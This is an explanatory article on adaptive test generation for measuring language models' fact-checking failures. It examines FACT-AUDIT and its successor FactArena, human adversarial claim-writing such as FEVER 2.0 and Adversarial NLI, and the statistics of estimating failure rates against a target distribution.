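# Adaptive test generation for finding the limits of a language model's fact-checking

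## Fact-checking tests, and the two aims of making them adaptive

Fact-checking means deciding whether a statement is true and giving the reasons. Organisations such as PolitiFact, an American site that has rated political claims since 2007, do it by hand. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now do some of it too, often when someone pastes a rumour into a chat and asks whether it's true. The basic way to test such a model is to collect claims already known to be true or false, ask the model about each one and count its mistakes.

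A fact-checking test usually uses a list of claims fixed in advance, whereas an adaptive test runs in rounds. After each round, a generator, which may be another language model or a simpler procedure, uses the model's mistakes so far to write, rewrite or select similar claims. This finds mistakes faster than a fixed list would. But a test that is good at finding mistakes can be useless for estimating how often they happen, and vice versa. The share of mistakes in an adaptive test is a poor guide to how often the model goes wrong in ordinary use, because the claims weren't chosen to resemble it.

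### What the model receives and returns

The tested model receives a claim, and sometimes some material to check it against. In *FACT-AUDIT* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind one of the main adaptive tests, the model must give a verdict (factual, non-factual or not enough information) and a written justification. A judge, either a person or another model, then decides whether the answer is a failure. If the judge has a reference answer, it grades against that verdict and explanation, which the tester treats as correct.

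A model can reach the right verdict but justify it poorly. Lin and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, correctly accepted the claim that bamboo can grow up to 35 inches in a day, but wrote in its justification that 35 inches is 91 centimetres, when it is 88.9. Most evaluations would have missed this error. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of 64 studies, points out that accuracy and similar scores reduce an answer to right or wrong, overlook the reasoning, and can mislead when one label dominates the test set. In a small test with ten recent false claims, *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) found that three models correctly called most of them incorrect, but their reasoning aligned with that of humans at rates of 64.7% for GPT-5, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 11.8% for Qwen3-32B.

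The fact-checking task depends heavily on what information the model has. In closed-book checking, it has only the claim and what it learned in training. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which the checker must judge without looking anything up. When the tester supplies evidence, the checker must instead judge whether the evidence supports the claim. If the supplied document places the tower in Lyon, a checker that follows the document should reject the claim, even though the claim is true.

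Some tests supply a real or simulated social media thread, in which useful signals are mixed with guesses and jokes. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4o in all three settings, and it failed on 23.05% of bare claims, 15.40% of claims with a thread and 10.61% of claims with evidence. Their generator targeted the model's weaknesses, so the order of these figures is more informative than their size.

When a test involves search, the model (or a program around it) has to find the evidence before judging the claim, so a failure may come from the search rather than the judgement. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, replaced retrieved passages with the ones human annotators had marked as relevant, and accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points across models. On a set of social-media posts about climate, adding retrieved passages made the language models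 less accurate than they were with the claim alone. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has separate tests for knowledge held in the model, for search and for answers grounded in a document, although its headline score averages them with a test on images.

### How well current models do

*VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful recent figures. It collects claims that professional fact-checkers have examined and adds a new batch every quarter. The batch for the first quarter of 2026 has 1,000 claims, many with images or video. Half of the claims are acceptable as presented and half are not. The table gives the percentage of claims that each model sorted correctly into acceptable, uncertain or compromised.

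| Model | Without search | With search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4 | 90.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2 | 89.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1 | 82.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0 | 77.1 |

Their preferred measure is squared error on a scale from −1 to +1, which penalizes a flipped verdict far more than a cautious one. Claude Opus 4.6 comes first in both columns on that measure, so even the ranking depends on what counts as a failure.

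Accuracy in checking claims against supplied documents has levelled off, at least on the best-known leaderboard for this task. The six best published systems have a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported claims) between 77.8% and 79.5%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), a vendor's report on its own checker, gives that checker a score of 79.51%. Scientific claims look easier to check. The system in *SciTrue* (2026), which includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, scored 96.2% on the development set of a shared task where claims come in pairs.

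Older results need to be interpreted with more care. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. Without search or other help, the standard models scored a macro F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3 on PolitiFact's six-step scale. (Macro F1 runs from 0 to 1 and counts every label equally, however rare.) With summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best model reached 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top three results 96% of the time, so to a large extent the models only had to find the answer and copy it.

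The studies of adaptive testing mostly examined models that newer releases have superseded. In FACT-AUDIT, Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several small open models. The failure percentages they reported describe those older models, but the methods can be applied to others and judged separately from how well those models performed.

### Putting a number on failure

Suppose a newsroom receives three kinds of claim, and someone has worked out how often the tested model fails on each. (The figures are invented.)

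| Kind of claim | Share of claims, p | Failure probability, r | p × r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple facts | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Statistics | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| Misleading headlines | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.018 |

The shares make up the target distribution p, the stated population of claims over which the newsroom wants a failure rate. For any single try at a claim, the failure indicator F equals 1 if the model fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability r(x) is the chance that F equals 1 when the tester asks once about claim x, or about a claim drawn from cell x, a cell being one row of the table. It is a probability even for a single claim, since a model may answer the same question differently on another day. The failure rate μ is the average of F when claims come from p:

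μ = Σ p(x) r(x) = 0.007 + 0.015 + 0.018 = 0.04.

So the model fails on 4% of the claims the newsroom receives. Misleading headlines make up only 5% of the claims but account for nearly half of the failures.

A model's failure rate is defined only for a given p, and the choice of p can matter more than anything else. Rothermel and colleagues found that only about 0.3% of published fact-checks concern acceptable claims, because fact-checkers pick suspicious ones. To balance their test, they rewrote compromised claims into correct versions. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a mean squared error of 1.210 on the acceptable half and 0.049 on the compromised half, or about 0.63 overall. Weighting the same answers in the proportions that fact-checkers publish gives roughly 0.05. The model might be good enough for a newsroom that mostly sees hoaxes, but it isn't for a reader who mostly checks true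 statements.

### What random sampling costs

The plain way to estimate μ is to draw n claims independently from p, ask the model once about each, and take the share of failures. Statisticians call this Monte Carlo sampling. Each F has variance μ(1−μ), so the standard error of the average, its typical distance from the true value, is

√(μ(1−μ)/n).

Say the newsroom wants a standard error no larger than a tenth of μ. Setting the expression equal to μ/10 and solving for n gives

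n = 100(1−μ)/μ.

For a failure rate of 4% that is 100 × 0.96/0.04 = 2,400 claims. For a failure rate of 0.1% it is 100 × 0.999/0.001 = 99,900. Both samples contain about 100 failures (96 and 99.9 on average), because the precision depends mainly on the number of failures. A better model therefore takes more claims to measure. One standard error is also a lenient target. Bringing a 95% interval to within a tenth of μ on either side takes nearly four times as many claims.

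Rothermel and colleagues estimate that each quarterly batch of 1,000 labelled claims costs about $660 to construct, not counting a good deal of time on their own hardware. At 66 cents a claim, the 0.1% case would cost about $66,000 before any queries to the tested model.

### Where fixed test sets fall short

The same arithmetic explains the complaint that fixed sets turn up few failures for the money. At a 4% failure rate, a tester who wants mistakes to study pays for 25 claims per mistake, or $16.50 at the price above. Claims that every model gets right also don't help compare models. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 400 claims from two public datasets, and all 16 models they tested gave the correct verdict on 85 of them.

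Leakage is a worse problem than expense because it makes the score wrong. Test claims and their verdicts are on the public web, which models train on. Rothermel and colleagues compared claims from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Without search, average squared error rose from roughly 0.6 to above 0.8 after the cutoff, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro from around 0.3 to over 0.7. They read this as strong evidence that models have partly memorised old claims along with their verdicts. Some of the rise is surely because a model without search can't know about events after its training. Either way, a good score on old claims overstates how well the model will do on new ones.

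Some remedies for leakage are not adaptive. Rothermel and colleagues renew their claims every quarter, regardless of which models failed on which claims, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* keeps some of its prompts private.

A test set can also stop separating good systems while their scores are still well below 100%. Hobbs and Hinson ran 29,320 claims and still got a 95% interval about two points wide, which covers most of the gap between the leading systems. The leaderboard gives its eleven datasets equal weight, even though three of them have fewer than 600 claims. Near the top of the scale, the remaining errors may come from faults in the test. The failure audit in *SciTrue* attributes most of the system's remaining errors to a ceiling in the benchmark. *SciTrue* also reports that the order of the released items gave away the labels.

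Labels also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined five widely used factuality benchmarks and found that a considerable portion of their samples were outdated. A model that answers with the newer fact is marked wrong. Other labels were wrong or debatable from the start, as *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found in fact-verification datasets. Generating new claims does not by itself solve this problem.

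### Searching and estimating

Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars had the same two aims earlier, and *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) defines them formally. Falsification searches for any input x on which the system violates its specification. Failure probability estimation estimates how likely a violation is when inputs are drawn from a stated distribution. When the inputs are claims, this probability is μ.

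A search for fact-checking failures should find many distinct ones, because a hundred rewordings of a single mistake teach the developers about only one mistake. Falsification methods have a known weakness here. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) reports that they tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. The other aim is to estimate μ, with an interval that contains the true value as often as its stated confidence level implies, and this can be done without finding any interesting failures.

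Here are two ways for the newsroom to spend 500 claims:

- All 500 are misleading headlines: about 180 failures, and a raw failure rate of 36%, nine times the true μ.
- All 500 come at random from p: about 20 failures, and an estimate near 4% with a standard error of 0.9 points.

The headlines are more useful for collecting failures, provided the 180 aren't all the same failure, but the random draw is more useful for deciding whether to rely on the model for the whole inbox.

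*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that the two aims need not compete, because a method that estimates the failure probability also generates a distribution of failures, and so finds individual failures too. This argument is fair for a method that deliberately samples where failures are likely and then corrects for having done so. It is much less persuasive for plain random sampling, which would usually find no failures in 500 claims when μ = 0.1%.

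The correction uses importance weights, which count a claim more heavily if the test under-sampled it relative to p and less heavily if the test over-sampled it. Lin and colleagues appeal to the same idea in FACT-AUDIT. But weights can only adjust the results for claims that were tested. The run of 500 headlines contains nothing from the other 95% of the newsroom's claims, where more than half of the failures are, so weighting its results cannot recover those failures.

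## Generating new claims from past mistakes: FACT-AUDIT

The success of an adaptive test depends on how it finds its claims, and FACT-AUDIT has a language model write them. Lin and colleagues published FACT-AUDIT in July 2025 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It is the fullest example so far of a test that uses a model's earlier mistakes to generate new fact-checking claims.

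The test is a loop with five roles:

1. The Appraiser lists the kinds of claim to test, called scenarios.
2. The Inquirer writes ten seed claims for each scenario, and the Quality Inspector checks them.
3. The tested model answers, and the Evaluator grades each answer from 1 to 10.
4. The Prober takes past claims with their grades and writes a harder one, which goes back to step 3. This happens up to 30 times per scenario.
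5. The Appraiser looks at where the model did worst, then either proposes a new scenario or stops.

Lin and colleagues call these roles agents, but each one is GPT-4o with a different prompt. The Evaluator is the judge, and the other four together are the generator. Fact-checking systems also often divide their work among several agents, which Rahman and colleagues describe as a growing trend, but FACT-AUDIT uses its agents to test a model's fact-checking.

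### The first claims

The Appraiser starts with three broad groups. Complex claims take detailed analysis and several sources to check, fake news is deliberately made up or distorted, and social rumours spread before anyone has verified them. Each group contains narrower scenarios, such as multi-step reasoning under complex claims, or a headline that doesn't match its story under fake news.

The Inquirer's prompt contains the whole list and an instruction to write ten test cases on one scenario. Each test case has a claim, a "key point" (a short sentence on what the case is meant to test), a test mode and any accompanying material. The test mode determines whether the claim appears alone, with evidence or with a social media thread. For evidence, the instructions are to quote more than three passages word for word from Wikipedia, some for the claim, some against it and some neutral. For a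 thread, they are to include replies more than two levels deep, which may be noisy but must be useful.

GPT-4o writes all of this, including the supposed quotations, without looking anything up. FACT-AUDIT lists giving the agents a way to do so as future work. The Quality Inspector therefore starts by searching Wikipedia, as a coarse check that the evidence could have come from there. GPT-4o then checks the cases against a list of criteria, for example that the key point isn't needlessly ambiguous and that the topics differ from one another. In the published algorithm, the Inspector only accepts or rejects claims, but its prompt has GPT-4o rewrite any case that falls short.

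### Grading the bamboo claim

A complex claim in the evidence mode, that bamboo can grow up to 35 inches in a day, shows how the grading works. Its key point refers to "the annual growth rate of bamboo", although the claim is about a single day, so the Inspector evidently doesn't catch every error. The claim comes with four pieces of evidence, which refer to Wikipedia, Guinness World Records, a University of Florida service and the Missouri Botanical Garden. The first two give a maximum of 91 centimetres, or 36 inches, in a day.

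The Evaluator needs a reference answer before it can grade. Three copies of GPT-4o, set to vary their output, vote on a good answer to the same question, and another call to GPT-4o checks the winning answer and revises it if necessary. The tested model gets the same prompt that produced the reference answer.

GPT-4o, the model being tested, got the verdict right but gave the metric equivalent of 36 inches for the claim's 35 inches. The Evaluator accepted the verdict but criticized the conversion. It also found too little detail on the special conditions such growth requires, which the reference answer had emphasized, and graded the answer 2.

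The grading prompt caps the grade at 3 if either the verdict is wrong or the justification is poor. A grade of 3 or below counts as a failure, so F = 1 for the bamboo claim.

### Writing the next claim

The claim, the answer, the grade and the Evaluator's comment go into a memory pool for that scenario. The Prober's prompt then gives GPT-4o ten past cases, with their key points and scores, and instructions to write one new case aimed at a score below 3. The prompt describes such a score as a sign of complexity and difficulty. The new case must stay within the scenario, avoid the topics of the earlier ones, and be one that a careful human fact-checker with common sense could settle.

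Lin and colleagues don't print the claim that followed the bamboo one. Since the Prober has to change the topic, a good next claim might be that a cheetah running at 70 miles per hour covers more than 40 metres every second. This example is invented, and the claim is false because the actual figure is about 31 metres. GPT-4o's response would show whether it has a general problem with units or made a single mistake.

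But it's unclear whether the Prober had enough information to identify units as the problem. One of its guidelines refers to the tested model's answer and to the comment on the score, but the printed template has places only for the case, the key point and the score. Unless the case includes the answer and the comment, GPT-4o receives the bamboo claim's score of 2 without the reason for it. The method would still be adaptive, but much less than its description suggests.

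Nothing in the loop checks that a new claim is harder. The tested model answers it, the Evaluator grades the answer, and the claim joins the pool whatever the grade. In the published algorithm, the Quality Inspector checks only the seed claims, not the later ones that GPT-4o writes to produce low scores. A low score can therefore come from a confusing claim or a faulty reference answer as well as from a difficult claim.

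### Adding scenarios and stopping

After the model has been tested on every scenario, GPT-4o, acting as the Appraiser, gets a second prompt with the list of scenarios, the tested model's average grade on each and some of the cases it answered badly, which might include the bamboo claim. GPT-4o is asked whether the list is comprehensive. If it answers no, it proposes a new scenario and explains how it found it. A further prompt is used to check that the proposal is meaningful, text-only and different enough from the existing scenarios. An accepted scenario then goes through the same process, starting with ten seed claims.

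GPT-4o, which helped write the list, replies with a stop signal if it judges the list comprehensive, and the test ends after three such signals. This rule doesn't use a target number of failures or an estimate of how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered.

FACT-AUDIT describes the Prober's claims as draws from a distribution that depends on the memory pool, and the change of scenarios as a transition probability. It makes both updates by prompting GPT-4o, with the randomness setting at 1, rather than by fitting these distributions to the results, as some methods for testing aircraft do. The model's parameters stay the same, and past scores affect the next claim only as text in the prompt. The process never yields the probability that GPT-4o would write a particular claim, which is the q(x) that an importance weight needs.

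### What the metrics count

Lin and colleagues report three figures. The main one is the Insight Mastery Rate, or IMR:

IMR = (answers graded 3 or below) / (all answers).

The name is confusing because a high IMR is bad for the tested model. The "insight" is the tester's insight into the model's limits. IMR is the average of F over the claims in the test. It isn't μ, because the claims don't come from any stated population p.

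The Justification Flaw Rate, or JFR, counts only the failures in which the verdict was right:

JFR = (answers with a correct verdict and a poor justification) / (all answers).

Subtracting JFR from IMR therefore gives the share of wrong verdicts, if the Evaluator followed its instructions. The third figure, Grade, is the average score on a scale of 1 to 10.

A justification can be rated poor without containing an error. One test claim said that a private organisation had built a secret moon colony for celebrities, and it came with a simulated thread of users who doubted it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "Non-Factual" and explained that there was no credible evidence and that the users suspected a hoax. The Evaluator gave it a 3 because it didn't discuss the users' doubts in detail or mention that one of them had compared the story to a fake Mars mission. Most people would not call this a failure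 of fact-checking, but IMR counts it the same as an answer that accepted the claim as true.

### Results for 13 models

The table gives the overall results, sorted by IMR. The column for wrong verdicts is IMR minus JFR.

| Tested model | IMR (%) | JFR (%) | Wrong verdicts (%) | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.02 | 3.55 | 8.47 | 7.21 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.00 | 3.50 | 12.50 | 7.17 |
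| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.34 | 5.96 | 18.38 | 6.78 |
| Gemini-Pro | 27.25 | 8.62 | 18.63 | 6.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.76 | 8.14 | 23.62 | 5.91 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 34.10 | 12.38 | 21.72 | 5.83 |
| Llama3-8B | 38.67 | 15.60 | 23.07 | 5.25 |
| Gemma2-9B | 39.70 | 26.78 | 12.92 | 4.94 |
| Llama2-7B | 45.49 | 20.68 | 24.81 | 4.88 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 47.52 | 16.77 | 30.75 | 4.91 |
| GLM4-9B | 51.67 | 15.24 | 36.43 | 4.88 |
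| Mistral-7B | 54.79 | 23.34 | 31.45 | 4.34 |
| Llama2-13B | 57.28 | 19.50 | 37.78 | 4.25 |

The broad order is plausible, with large, then-recent models near the top and small ones near the bottom. Oddly, Llama2-13B did worse than the smaller Llama2-7B, and Llama3.1-8B did worse than the older Llama3-8B. Each model was tested on its own set of 810 to 1,200 claims, so differences in their scores may partly reflect differences between the tests. GPT-4o's first place is also somewhat suspect, since GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference answers and graded the responses.

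Gemma2-9B gave the wrong verdict on about 13% of the claims it checked, roughly as often as Qwen2.5-72B, but its IMR is more than twice as high because the Evaluator rejected so many of its explanations. The 13 models would rank quite differently if only their verdicts counted.

All 13 models had a lower IMR on fake news than on complex claims. Results on rumours varied much more. The breakdown by scenario is available for Qwen2.5-72B, where the two hardest scenarios in each group were:

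- for complex claims, multi-step reasoning and aggregated statistical reasoning
- for fake news, mismatched headlines or captions and manipulated content
- for social rumours, "wishing" and "dreading" rumours

Mismatched headlines were the hardest scenario of all, even though they fall under fake news, the group this model handled best. A group average can hide a poor result like this, which is a fair argument for testing each scenario separately.

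For Qwen2.5-7B, IMR was 52.73% on politics, around 43% on both finance and law, and 24.32% on healthcare. FACT-AUDIT suggests that the model is particularly good at healthcare. It may be, but GPT-4o chose the claims and nobody matched them for difficulty across topics, so the healthcare claims may just have been easier.

Testing a model costs about $25 and takes 6 hours. A test has roughly 1,000 claims, so each claim costs about 2.5 cents, including its reference answer and grade. Rothermel and colleagues estimate a cost of 66 cents for each of their labelled claims. FACT-AUDIT is cheaper because it has GPT-4o invent the claims and their answers instead of collecting claims that fact-checkers have examined. A non-adaptive test built the same way would cost about as much.

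### Results by test mode

In separate runs, Lin and colleagues fixed the test mode for three of the models. Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same order as GPT-4o, failing most often on bare claims and least often with evidence. Llama3.1-8B's failure rate fell from 68.80% on bare claims to 38.16% with evidence, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 48.86% to 20.83%.

Splitting GPT-4o's failures into wrong verdicts and poor justifications changes the picture.

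| GPT-4o's test mode | IMR (%) | Poor justifications (%) | Wrong verdicts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | 23.05 | 16.67 | 6.38 |
| Claim with thread | 15.40 | 8.51 | 6.89 |
| Claim with evidence | 10.61 | 8.77 | 1.84 |

Evidence helped GPT-4o reach the right verdict, but most of the gap between the first row and the last comes from justifications. The thread didn't reduce wrong verdicts. The Evaluator may be stricter with answers from memory, or an answer may be easier to justify when the model has text to cite.

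The order also does not hold within the groups. On rumours, Qwen2.5-7B failed 53.96% of the time with the bare claim, 44.76% with evidence and 20.95% with a thread. On complex claims, the thread seems to have made the model worse, with a failure rate of 55.62% against 49.67% without it. That makes some sense, since a crowd is more likely to recognise a false rumour than to get a chain of calculations right.

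These runs are hard to reconcile with the main results. The main test mixed the three modes, so its JFR for GPT-4o should fall between the lowest and highest of the three. It was 3.55%, less than half the lowest, and the same mismatch appears within each of complex claims, fake news and rumours. Either the main test had easier claims or the Evaluator was more lenient in it. FACT-AUDIT reports averages over three random runs but not how much the runs differed. A difference of a few points between two models therefore shouldn't be given much weight.

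At least one published figure is probably a mistake. An appendix lists poor justifications as a share of each model's failures. For GPT-4o, the share is 30.89% for complex claims, 27.75% for fake news and 13.45% for rumours, but 72.30% overall, and an overall share can't be higher than all of its parts. The main results imply about 29.5% overall. The bare-claim run gives 72.30%, so the figure seems to come from the wrong run.

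### Starting from human-written claims

Claims written by GPT-4o might have quirks that distort the results. To check this, Lin and colleagues replaced the seed claims with the same number from Pinocchio, a human-curated fact-checking benchmark, and reran the test on three models.

| Tested model | IMR with GPT-4o's seeds (%) | IMR with human seeds (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 14.05 | 14.24 |
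| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.97 | 39.62 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 55.24 | 55.83 |

The figures are very close, and FACT-AUDIT concludes that this shows the test is fair. However, the comparison seems to cover only complex claims, which would fit Pinocchio's focus, and not fake news or rumours. The GPT-4o and Qwen figures in the middle column are identical to their complex-claim scores in the main results, rather than their overall scores (12.02% and 31.76%). Llama3.1-8B's complex-claim score in the main results, 55.83%, appears here under human seeds, so its two entries may be swapped.

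The comparison also changes only who wrote the seeds. In both versions of the test, GPT-4o wrote the later claims, produced the reference answers and did the grading, so any peculiarities in its claims would appear in both. The result is good evidence that the origin of the seeds makes little difference, but it doesn't show whether the later claims resemble anything a person would want checked.

### The missing controls

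FACT-AUDIT found many failures, including 119 among 990 claims for GPT-4o, but the experiments don't establish that it found them because it was adaptive.

The most important control missing from FACT-AUDIT is random generation, in which GPT-4o would write the same number of claims for the same scenarios, with the same judge, but without seeing any earlier results. If the tested model failed just as often, the memory pool and the Prober would have added nothing. This is a real possibility, because a language model can write tricky claims about statistics without knowing which model will answer them. The omission is more serious because FACT-AUDIT's own results show IMR falling as the iterations go on.

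A second control would keep the Prober but shuffle the scores. GPT-4o would still receive ten past cases and a request for a hard one, but the scores would be attached to the wrong cases. This would separate the effect of learning from mistakes from the effect of asking for a hard case. It would cost about another $25 per model.

It would also help to give Qwen2.5-72B the claims that the loop wrote for GPT-4o, and vice versa. If each model did worst on its own claims, the loop would have found weaknesses particular to that model. If both sets were equally hard for both models, the loop would have produced generally hard claims, which are still useful but could be part of a fixed test set.

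The best evidence for adaptation comes from the scenarios the Appraiser added during the test. Qwen2.5-72B did worse than average on eight of them: four for complex claims, three for fake news and one for rumours. One of the eight, aggregated statistical reasoning, was among the two hardest kinds of complex claim for this model. This is encouraging, but FACT-AUDIT doesn't report how many of the added scenarios were easier than average. If there were also eight of those, the Appraiser did no better than chance at finding hard ones.

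### Successors and replications

No other group appears to have published a replication of FACT-AUDIT. The university page for Lin and colleagues' paper shows two citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications. The code is public, so anyone with a modest budget could run the missing controls.

The general approach has spread. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) describes a family of tests in which language models write and check new questions, and it warns that these models can add biases and errors. *DeepFact* (2026) deals with part of that problem for deep-research systems, which search for sources and write long reports. The system under test supplies the claims and evidence, and people working with AI keep revising the labels during the evaluation. FACT-AUDIT does not revise a reference answer once GPT-4o has settled on it.

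FACT-AUDIT's direct successor, from the same lead author, is FactArena, the 2026 test in which all 16 models gave the correct verdict on 85 of 400 claims. Lin and colleagues made several changes that answer criticisms of the earlier design. The models share a pool of claims that began with two existing datasets. Four models from different families judge the answers, and none may judge its own. Testing a model is also cheaper, at about $15, and takes about 3 hours.

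FactArena adapts a claim only after every model gets it right. OpenAI's o4-mini first reverses the claim, so that a true one becomes false or a false one true. If all the models still get it right, o4-mini uses the judges' comments to make the claim harder. Average accuracy on the 85 easy claims fell from 100% to 68% after the reversal alone, then fell more slowly in later rounds.

Most of the drop to 68% could be a selection effect, although Lin and colleagues take it as a sign that the reversed claims are much harder. The 85 claims started at 100% because the researchers picked ones that every model had got right, and almost any change to claims picked that way will lower accuracy. Across the whole test, the models' accuracy ranged from 34.72% to 66.52%, so the reversed claims were, if anything, a little easier than the rest.

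FactArena includes versions of the test without the rewriting and without the reversal, which is more than FACT-AUDIT offered. But it compares these versions by how the models' ratings change (these are chess-style ratings based on head-to-head comparisons), not by how many failures each version finds for the same money. Like FACT-AUDIT, it also lacks a comparison with random generation at equal budget.

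A different problem appears in the paper's worked example, where the test marked OpenAI's o3 wrong for accepting a claim whose main fact is true. The original claim, which is correct, was that the footballer Kasper Schmeichel's father was voted the world's best goalkeeper in 1992 and 1993. The reversed claim was that the father never received this recognition, and both models in the example rejected it. The harder version is that he did receive it in both years, and that people still debate whether those years were the peak of the father's career. Its label is still "Refutes". GPT-4o rejected this version because one part of it lacked support, and the judges preferred its answer to o3's.

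## Rewriting existing claims until models misjudge them

A generator can also edit a claim whose verdict is already known. This avoids fact-checking the new claim separately, because the verdict stays the same if the edit changes only the wording and flips if the edit deliberately changes a fact. FactArena uses both kinds of edit. However, an edit intended to keep the verdict can change it without anyone noticing.

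### People as the editors

People wrote claims like these before language models could do it well, an early example being the FEVER 2.0 contest of 2019. FEVER is a large set of claims that paid workers wrote from Wikipedia, each labeled as supported, refuted or not enough information. In the contest, "builders" submitted fact-checking systems, "breakers" wrote claims to fool them, and "fixers" tried to repair the weaknesses. Breakers could submit 50 trial claims twice a day and see how eight systems scored on them, so they could adapt their claims to the systems' mistakes.

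*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) reports that every system did much worse on the breakers' claims than on ordinary FEVER claims. An answer counted only if both the verdict and the evidence were right. The system that did best on ordinary claims scored 68.46% on them and 35.82% on the breakers' claims. The system that came second to last on ordinary claims, with 57.36%, did best on the breakers' claims, with 37.31%.

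Between 15% and 35% of the claims from each of the three breaker teams that qualified were ungrammatical, wrongly labelled or against the guidelines. The organisers therefore multiplied each team's score by its share of correct claims, which changed the winner from a team called NbAuzDrLqg to one called TMLab. The systems had lost an average of 79.6% of the available points on NbAuzDrLqg's claims and 78.8% on TMLab's, but only 65% of NbAuzDrLqg's claims were correct, against 85% of TMLab's.

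The organisers scored the same eight systems that the breakers could practise on, so the results don't show how hard the claims would be for a system the breakers had never seen. Any test that collects claims by trying them on particular models has this drawback, and an experiment from the same year shows how large the effect can be.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, gave paid writers a short passage and asked for a statement that the passage supports, contradicts or leaves open. This resembles checking a claim against supplied evidence. Each writer kept trying until the model chose the wrong label or the attempts ran out, and other people then checked whether that label was really wrong. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new statements and started again. The model had confirmed errors on 18.33% of the statements in the first round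 and 8.60% in the third. Over all three rounds, the checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors.

The next table gives the accuracy of two language models, BERT and the newer RoBERTa, after training on the same two standard datasets.

| Model | Round 1, written against BERT (%) | Round 2, written against RoBERTa (%) | Round 3, written against RoBERTa (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
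| RoBERTa | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

Which model scores higher depends on which one the writers were trying to fool. BERT scored zero in round 1 because that test set contained only statements it had got wrong. RoBERTa scores higher than BERT on both standard datasets, but it fell behind once the writers targeted a RoBERTa model. In the later rounds, both models scored below the 33% or so expected from random guessing, so the writers did find weaknesses that the two models share.

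*Dynabench* (2021) turned this procedure into an open web platform, where people write examples against current models over several rounds. One team used it to build a sentiment analysis dataset, and *Dynatask* (2022) reports that they added prompts to encourage natural and varied examples. The data still depend on the model used to collect them. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that data collected this way are harder, and found signs that they disproportionately affect the model they were written against. Such data can also become outdated quickly. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) gives the example of SWAG, a dataset that most models did poorly on when it came out but that was "solved" soon after BERT arrived.

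*Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021) introduced a game in which the opponent was another person. Google employees wrote true or false claims from Wikipedia pages and marked the evidence. A second player then saw two claims and had to pick the false one before time ran out, losing points for each piece of evidence they used. The claim's writer earned points if the second player needed time or evidence but answered correctly, and nothing if the answer was wrong. This rule removes the reward for writing an impossible or mislabelled claim, a safeguard that FACT-AUDIT's scoring lacks.

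The game produced 12,968 claims, and players chose incorrectly 20.4% of the time. A classifier given the claims without evidence was right on 61.9% of them, compared with 79.1% of those in FEVER, so fewer could be judged from their wording alone.

A computer system still influenced the claims, because the writers could see which passages a simple keyword search would find as they worked. That search found 21.2% of the right evidence in its top five results, compared with 44.1% for FEVER. The rate for a neural search method, whose results the writers didn't see, fell much less, from 50.4% for FEVER to 42.6%.

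### Keeping a verdict and flipping one

One of the FEVER 2.0 teams edited dates by rule. It would change "in 2001" to "4 years before 2005", for example, or to "between 1999 and 2003". Both edits look harmless, but they have different effects on a false claim. Euro banknotes entered circulation in January 2002, so here is what happens if the original claim has the wrong year:

| Claim | Correct verdict |
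| --- | --- |
| Euro banknotes entered circulation in 2001. | False |
| Euro banknotes entered circulation four years before 2005. | False |
| Euro banknotes entered circulation between 1999 and 2003. | True |

The second claim requires a subtraction but means the same as the first. The third is vaguer and happens to be true. If the tester copies the label "false" from the original, a model that correctly accepts the third claim gets marked wrong.

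The vaguer wording would have been safe if the original had been true, because anything a true claim implies is also true. A rewrite of a false claim must instead imply the original, or it may turn out to be true. An editing rule that works for both kinds of claim needs both implications, so the original and the rewrite must mean the same thing.

Flipping a verdict is easier to control, because one wrong detail is enough. Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, had language models insert a specified kind of error, such as a swapped name or a reversed cause, into text that a document supports. One such edit turns "The company forecast growth" into "The company grew". The models had to explain each change as they made it. Human experts checked 100 samples, with a 95% agreement rate on whether the inserted errors were valid.

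However, an edit like this changes the correct verdict only when the claim is judged against the document, since the company may well have grown as forecast. "The company grew" is therefore a good test claim for a model that has the document, but a poor one for closed-book checking unless someone finds out whether the company did grow.

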